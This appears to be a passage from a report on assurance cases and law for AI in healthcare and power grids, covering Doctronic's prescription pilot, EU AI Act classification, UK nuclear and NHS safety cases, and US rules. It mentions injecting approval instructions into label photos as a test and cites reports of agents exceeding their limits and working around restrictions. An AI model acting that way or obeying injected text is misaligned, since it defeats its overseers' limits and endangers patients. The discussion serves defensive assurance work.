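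A better test would have actors or another AI play patients who reveal certain facts only if the agent asks properly. Doctors would write the cases, and the developers would count how often the agent uncovered those facts. An AI patient allows thousands of trials, but it may reveal information more readily than a real person who is tired or embarrassed. A smaller set of tests with people would show how much this matters.

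Doctronic plans to have a language model check every conversation for errors. This could catch an agent that contradicts a guideline or gives advice outside its task. The checker is less likely to detect a missing question if both models were trained on similar material, and it cannot detect an illness the patient never mentioned. The company would need to plant known errors in conversations and measure how many the checker finds.

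### Patients who mislead the agent

Some patients will lie to get a drug. The identity check and the dispensing record make it harder to use another person's prescription, but they cannot reveal that a patient is hiding a side effect. A patient whose request the agent escalates could also start again and give different answers. Patients also lie to doctors, so a fair test would compare how often they deceive the agent with how often they deceive doctors. Patients may find it easier to practise on an agent, because they can try out answers at any time of day without raising suspicion.

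One defence is the identity check, which ties each person to a single account. Ordinary software could compare a patient's answers across attempts and send the case to a doctor if "dizzy every morning" becomes "no side effects" ten minutes later. Testers should also try photographs of labels with added instructions for the model to approve the request.

According to the status page, the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. An assurance case must also cover atypical users or state that it excludes them.

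### A model that changes

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found 31 per cent of the escalations, or about 9 per cent of all requests, too cautious. A less cautious agent may also approve some of the escalations that physicians agreed with, which make up another 19 per cent of requests. The 91 per cent agreement rate would then apply to a version that Doctronic no longer used. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry for the agent to become less cautious.

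If the language model comes from another company, that company's updates could also make the results out of date. The agreement provides for regular updates and for training on clinical outcomes, but it does not require a new round of physician review after a change. A safer rule would keep the model version fixed between updates and require rerunning a standard set of test conversations before each one. After the update, the agent would return to Phase One for a set number of patients.

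### Keeping within its authority

An instruction such as "renew only drugs on this list" is text that a language model reads, and the model may not follow it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both published reports of AI agents that exceeded their limits. In the institute's test, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. Anthropic found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Those agents had far more freedom than a renewal agent needs, so the reports don't show how often Doctronic's agent would do anything similar. But they do show that a written instruction is poor evidence that an agent will stay within its limits.

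Stronger evidence would come from a gateway, a conventional program that every order from the agent must pass through to reach a pharmacy. The gateway would compare each order with the patient's existing prescription and block it if the drug, strength or dose differed, if the drug was not on the list, or if the supply exceeded 90 days. Engineers could test it with thousands of forbidden orders. This claim would then not depend on the agent's reliability, as with the limiter on the transformer's pumps.

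What the agent tells the patient would not pass through the gateway. The agent could therefore change the treatment without sending an order, for example by advising someone to halve a dose. That part of the claim still depends on tests of the conversations and on the model that checks what the agent says.

It also works only for renewals, where there is an earlier prescription to compare against. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme now includes pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and Yesil reports that one of the new uses is first-time prescriptions for acne. For a first prescription, a gateway could check that the drug is on a list and the dose is below a maximum, but the agent or a doctor would still have to choose the drug.

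## What the law requires, and whether an assurance case satisfies it

Whether an AI system meets the rules is a separate question from whether it is safe enough in a particular place. Utah, for example, made its renewal pilot lawful by promising not to enforce certain rules, but this did not change how safe the agent was.

Suppose that in 2028 a supplier in the European Union (EU) sells a grid company an agent that switches substations by itself, with every document the law requires. The company has an old coupler that sometimes jams halfway, which the supplier could not have known, so the agent is unsafe on this grid even though it meets the rules. After the company replaces the coupler and repeats the tests, the agent is safe enough. But an engineer has been deleting the agent's event logs every month to free up storage, so the company is still breaking EU law, which requires operators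 to keep those logs for at least six months.

### Where the safety case is itself a legal duty

British nuclear regulation explicitly requires something close to an assurance case. Of the 36 standard conditions in a nuclear site licence, Condition 23 requires the operator to produce a safety case and derive from it the limits within which the plant must stay. If an AI set the flow through a heat exchanger, the range fixed by the valve stops could become one of these limits, and running outside it would breach the licence. Condition 22 requires the operator to grade changes to an existing plant by how much they could affect safety.

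The operator writes the case, and people who did not work on it review it. Serious changes also go to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which includes outside members. ONR examines a selection of cases and can forbid the operator to start work until ONR agrees. The operator remains responsible for safety even after ONR agrees.

None of these conditions mentions AI. In 2024 ONR described its regime as goal-setting, non-prescriptive, focused on outcomes and neutral between technologies. The legal test is ALARP, so an operator that meets it has also shown that the risk on its own site is acceptable. A regulator can still accept a bad case, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod, but then the operator has also failed the legal test.

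English hospitals have a similar duty, but no body in ONR's position checks it. Two NHS standards each require a clinical safety case, DCB0129 from the makers of health software and DCB0160 from the organisations that use it (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022, *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*). The maker's case covers the product, while the hospital's covers its use on that hospital's wards, with its own staff and other software. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves its case. No outside body has to accept either case before the hospital switches the system on. NHS Digital wrote the 2018 versions with conventional software in mind, and NHS England, which later absorbed it, has put both standards under review.

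Laher and colleagues held workshops with two makers of medical AI to compare their practice with AMLAS, the University of York's method. One maker's AI reads mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need emergency care. Both judged safety mostly by performance scores, and neither explicitly traced those scores to the wider system's safety needs. The second maker aimed for an "area under the curve" (the probability that the model ranks a patient who will need emergency care above one who won't) of more than 0.80. A model can reach that score and still miss most of the patients at risk if the hospital sets the cut-off too high.

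The sample was only two companies, and practice may have improved since 2022. Laher and colleagues also stress that the gaps they found do not mean that either maker failed to comply with its legal obligations. That is worrying, because it suggests that a maker could comply without explaining why its scores were good enough.

### Whether a grid AI counts as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A grid company must therefore first decide whether its AI is a safety component.

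The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, rewrote the definition. An AI system can qualify if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The law firm DLA Piper contrasts an AI that saves energy in a factory, whose failure may only waste energy, with one that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down. The AI that controls the transformer's pumps falls between the two, because it is meant to save electricity but could overheat the transformer without its limiter. With the limiter, no output from the AI can overheat the transformer, so the company could argue that the AI is not a safety component. A sound tolerance argument may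 therefore mean that the high-risk rules don't apply to an AI, although the company would need something close to an assurance case to prove it.

The switching agent cannot avoid the legal requirements in this way. The company might describe the agent's purpose as optimising the network, but a switching error could cut off a city.

People disagree about whether the definition is too broad or too narrow. The preamble to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old wording was unclear and risked covering systems that posed little danger. An AI doesn't perform a safety function merely because it works inside a regulated product. The concern about covering low-risk systems is reasonable, because under too broad a definition a small company that sells demand forecasts could face the same paperwork as one that sells protective equipment.

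Even before the amendment, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, stakeholders and researchers often called the old definition too narrow because it risked leaving out uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' electricity use to better times. If one AI controlled 100,000 heat pumps that draw 3 kilowatts each, switching them all on at once would raise demand by 300 megawatts. The AI's purpose would be to cut bills, and whether its failure endangered anyone would depend on how much reserve the grid had at that moment. The provider, the company that develops the AI or markets it under its own name, may not know how large that reserve is.

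The European Commission tried to settle such cases with examples, in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It published them in May, before the amendment, and the Florence School expected the final version by the end of the year. The electricity examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are hard to reconcile:

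| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Yes | None given beyond the function itself |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
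| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |

The first two may well be the same product, marketed differently. The reason given for the outage warning covers false alarms but not missed outages, though operators who come to rely on the warnings may stop looking for outages themselves. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but still leaves it out. A company that sells such a forecast could comply fully with the Act without having shown anything about grid safety.

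McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, explains that an infrastructure AI is high-risk only if a member state has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. If two neighbouring grid companies buy the same agent and only one has been designated, the high-risk rules cover only that company's agent. The designated company need not tell its supplier about its status and can instead demand a compliant product in the contract.

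The Act may still cover a planning tool that has no trained model. The amendment lists systems based on search and optimisation as a type of AI, and TenneT's GridOptions could be one. If such a tool were high-risk, the Act's data requirements would apply only to its test data.

### DNV's cable monitor

DNV, the assurance company, worked through this classification for its own product Smart Cable Guard, which detects electrical signals in medium-voltage cables to find weak spots before they fail and locate faults after they happen. *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application*, by Agrell, the company's digital assurance director, describes how eight experts in energy, AI, law and assurance assessed the product.

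The group first asked whether the product was AI. It combines machine-learning models with simpler statistical rules, and the group decided that it contained two elements of AI. They then asked whether using its output could directly put people or property at risk. Because customers receive advice and decide for themselves what to repair, the group placed the product below high-risk, in the category with only transparency duties. Agrell notes that this result depends on the product being used as an advisory tool.

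DNV's conclusion is probably right, but its reason may not be enough. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because the classification depends on its intended purpose. McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions in the draft includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if ignored, which is roughly what a cable monitor does. DNV could better argue that the cables' protective equipment works independently of the monitor, since the Commission uses this reason to exclude an AI that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines.

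If a customer connected the monitor to a switch so that it cut off suspect cables automatically, its purpose would change, and the customer could become the legal provider of a new high-risk system. Under the amendment, DNV would then have to give the customer its documentation, the known ways the monitor fails, and access for testing. DNV could avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn the monitor into a high-risk system.

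### Dates, and who checks

The high-risk duties for infrastructure AI apply from 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Infrastructure systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A grid company that installs an agent in November 2027 therefore has a legal reason to avoid significant design changes, even as the agent's operating envelope goes out of date.

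Under *Annex VI* of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of an infrastructure AI does its own assessment. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, no outside assessor takes part, though the Commission can require one later. A grid company that builds its own agent is both provider and user, so the same company could design, assess and operate it. National authorities can investigate, but the provider does not need their approval before the system is used.

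A provider would normally follow harmonised standards, technical documents that give it a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. A company preparing now has to choose its own targets for a grid agent's accuracy and robustness.

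*Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators* (Pisz-Weglarz, 2025), a master's thesis with a case study of Austria's grid operator, shows what this preparation can involve. Pisz-Weglarz turned the Act into checklists, compared them with an international standard for managing AI, and wrote new controls for legal duties the standard did not cover. She also rated the risk of grid operations separately from the risk of the AI used in them, which should help a company notice when a tool that looks minor supports a major task.

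### The Act's duties beside an assurance case

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main duties. Each can supply part of an assurance case, but the company still has to add something, usually about its own site.

| Duty | What it can contribute | What the switching agent's case still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | A list of hazards; pass marks set before testing | Reasons to think the list is good enough for this grid |
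| Article 10: data | Evidence that the training and test data are relevant and representative | A comparison with this grid's flows, including its worst days |
| Article 11: technical documentation | A description of the system, its design choices and its test results | An argument from these to the claim that switching is safe |
| Article 12: logging | A record of what the agent did | Someone who reads it, and findings that would end the agent's authority |
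| Article 13: instructions for use | The performance to expect and the known limits, which help to define the operating envelope | Evidence that the agent disconnects outside those limits |
| Article 14: human oversight | Controls with which a person can override or stop the agent | Drills that measure whether operators do so in time |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test scores, including under attack | A failure rate derived from the harm that a failure would do |

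The most important difference is that nothing in Articles 9 to 15 requires the provider to explain why the evidence, taken together, shows that the system is safe in a stated setting. The amended Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance with the duties, and providers must also give reasons for their main design choices. But the Act does not require them to list defeaters, estimate their confidence or record unresolved doubts for a reader to see. A provider could test the agent against random faults and against an attacker, file both reports correctly, and never explain why an attack would not mislead both the agent and its physics check at once.

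Article 9 comes closest to a safety case. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and ensure that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this, though presumably the provider does when it assesses itself.

The wording also differs from ALARP in how it treats cost, which could matter. Suppose an extra safeguard for the agent costs £5 million and would prevent an expected £20,000 of harm. Under ALARP, a British operator could refuse it because the cost is grossly disproportionate. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, but the same article covers only risks that design or information can "reasonably"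 reduce. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, which discusses the draft law, favoured the European Parliament's clearer wording on reasonableness, to keep the burden proportionate. The final text leaves courts and standards bodies to work out how the two phrases fit together.

The Act has another gap, which an ALARP case would fill. Articles 9 to 15 do not require a provider to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative, so a provider can comply with an agent that does no better than the shortlist of plans operators already have.

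An assurance case can also fall short of the Act. A safety case for the agent could be excellent and still not address fundamental rights, which Article 9 includes among the risks. The provider must also register the system with the authorities, sign a declaration of conformity, and report incidents. A company could satisfy every claim in its safety case and still miss the Act's two-day deadline for reporting a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Adding these duties to a good safety case is easier than constructing a safety argument from compliance documents, so the company should probably write the case first and then mark where it meets each article.

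Neither document settles who pays after an accident. The Florence School notes that the Act contains no liability rules. European product liability law now covers software, but a company whose network was damaged by a faulty AI would have to rely on national law.

### The separate route for medical devices

An AI that advises doctors on treatment normally counts as a medical device. If the device rules require an outside assessor, known as a notified body, that assessor also checks the AI duties in Articles 9 to 15 during its ordinary assessment of the device. A system like the AI Clinician would very likely need a notified body, because a wrong dose can kill. DERM went through this kind of review for its European mark, but the AI duties did not yet apply.

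Hospital patients in Europe are therefore protected by an independent check that grid customers lack, even though a blackout affects many people. This is probably because medical devices already had assessors and grid software did not.

MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* argues that this arrangement adds complexity without raising the standard, since the device rules are already strict, and that it may delay patients' access to new technology. The trade association represents the companies that bear the cost, but its complaint has some merit where both laws require the same file in different forms. Under the amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the AI duties because the device rules protect patients at least as well. MedTech Europe had wanted the Act not to apply directly to medical technology, but did not get this.

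The notified body still examines only the product, so it may confirm that doctors can override a recommended dose, but it won't find out whether a senior doctor answers the phone at night in a particular hospital. In England, the hospital's own safety case under DCB0160 should cover that.

### The United States

American regulators have asked for assurance cases at least once. Between 2005 and 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a set rate, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Many faults came from software or confusing controls. In guidance drafted in 2010 and finalised in 2014, the FDA recommended that companies applying to sell a new or changed pump submit a safety assurance case, with claims, arguments and evidence.

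The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignored it would risk not getting approval. It suits pumps because a pump that works correctly can still kill a patient if a nurse misreads its screen, and component tests don't cover that. If an AI chose the pump's rate, the argument would need another part to cover it. The FDA has not extended the request to AI devices in general. Many devices instead reach the market by a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a product already on sale. That comparison provides little information about a given hospital.

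The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators approve them. The standards bind the grid operator whatever software it uses. Operators must assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes and keep it within its limits, and the people in charge of the control desk must be certified. If an AI agent caused an overload, the operator could not pass responsibility to the agent's supplier.

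The security standards apply to AI more directly. For the more important control systems, the operator must authorise and record software changes, test how they affect security, and control who can connect from outside. A newly trained model would probably count as a software change, and an agent running in a supplier's data centre would raise difficult questions about outside access. These rules make it harder to tamper with the agent, but they do not require anyone to show that it makes good decisions when it has not been tampered with.

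The federal standards mostly leave local distribution networks to the states. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file within 60 days an inventory of every use of AI and their policies and procedures. The commission warned of a "growing dependency" and listed dangers such as invented answers, configuration errors and cyberattacks. It plans to judge the procedures against accepted frameworks for governing AI.

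An inventory is a modest requirement, but it has to come before any assurance case, because a company can't write one for a system it doesn't know it has. It could also reveal that ten utilities depend on the same supplier, which no single company's assurance case would show. The commission would learn much more if it also asked for the worst thing that could happen if each system were wrong for a day.

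### Goals or detailed rules

A prescriptive law specifies what the operator must do, whereas a goal-setting law, such as one that applies the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test, specifies the result and leaves the operator to choose how to achieve it and justify that choice.

The best argument for setting goals instead of detailed rules is that nobody knows enough about AI to write the rules. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. Under ONR's regime, operators could propose an AI without waiting for a new standard, and inspectors could ask for evidence at once. Goals also cover hazards legislators never imagined, such as the buyer's jammed coupler, because the duty is to make the particular site safe.

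The best argument for detailed rules is that they need less judgement to enforce. An inspector can check in an hour whether logs exist, but a specialist may need several weeks to decide whether an argument about simulated trials is sound. A company with better writers may also get an easier verdict on such an argument. Detailed rules treat competitors alike and tell a small firm what it has to do. They worked well for power presses in Britain, but people understood those machines better than they understand AI systems.

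Goal-based requirements therefore depend on someone competent to challenge the assurance case. ONR has specialist AI inspectors and few sites to oversee. The NHS standards set a similar goal for far more organisations, and each organisation approves its own case. A hospital with a weak clinical safety officer may produce a case that nobody else reads critically.

The AI Act mixes the two approaches. It prescribes that providers keep logs, but only sets the goal of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For infrastructure, it currently has the main weakness of each, because most of the standards that would give detailed instructions are missing and no outsider has to challenge the provider's answer. The Commission could address the second weakness fairly quickly by using its power to require outside assessment, perhaps only for AI that can operate grid equipment without human approval. It would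 need assessors who understand both grids and learned models, and there may not be many.

For a single hospital or local utility, some prescriptive rules are probably better than a goal alone. For example, a rule that any AI able to issue orders must send them through a conventional gateway would be easy to inspect, and would still leave the organisation to argue the rest of its case. The danger is that an operator who has ticked "gateway fitted" may stop there and not ask what the AI can do without sending an order.

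### When an update makes a new system

Both kinds of law have to deal with models that change. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

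Retraining the switching agent on last year's flows need not count if the original documents described the retraining, the tests and the pass marks. Allowing it to open four couplers when the assessment covered three probably would count. Giving an advisory agent authority to switch would count even if the model stayed the same, because it changes the agent's purpose.

A change that falls below the legal threshold can still affect the assurance case. The buyer's new coupler is not a modification of the AI, but it makes earlier tests of the whole system less relevant. Even if a planned retraining leaves the agent legally the same system, the company still has to show that the old test results apply to the new model. Adelard would probably want all the tests repeated.

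*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder example. A hospital's AI sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also alter the system, outside the provider's direct control. Its accuracy stays stable. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

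Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its set of commitments (such as accuracy, fairness and explanations) and how well it meets them. On this test, the new fairness constraints and explanations make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them. The test is useful because it catches changes that an accuracy score misses. But it is too strict if taken literally, because a system that became more accurate would also count as a different one. A regulator could fix this by setting a minimum level for each commitment and requiring reassessment only if the system falls below a minimum or the commitments change.

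The FDA handles planned changes through a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release an update that follows it without a new application. A change outside the plan goes through the usual review.

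This is close to good practice in an assurance case, because the maker commits to its tests before seeing the results. But small losses can add up if the plan compares each version only with the one before. If each new version of a skin cancer model may detect up to one percentage point fewer melanomas than the last, five updates could lower its sensitivity from 97 to 92 per cent without breaking the plan. The plan should also compare every version with a fixed minimum.

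Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If a maker tests 20 versions just below the minimum, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The maker may then truthfully report that the released version passed. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a final test on images the maker has never used, and the hospital should ask how many versions failed before this one.
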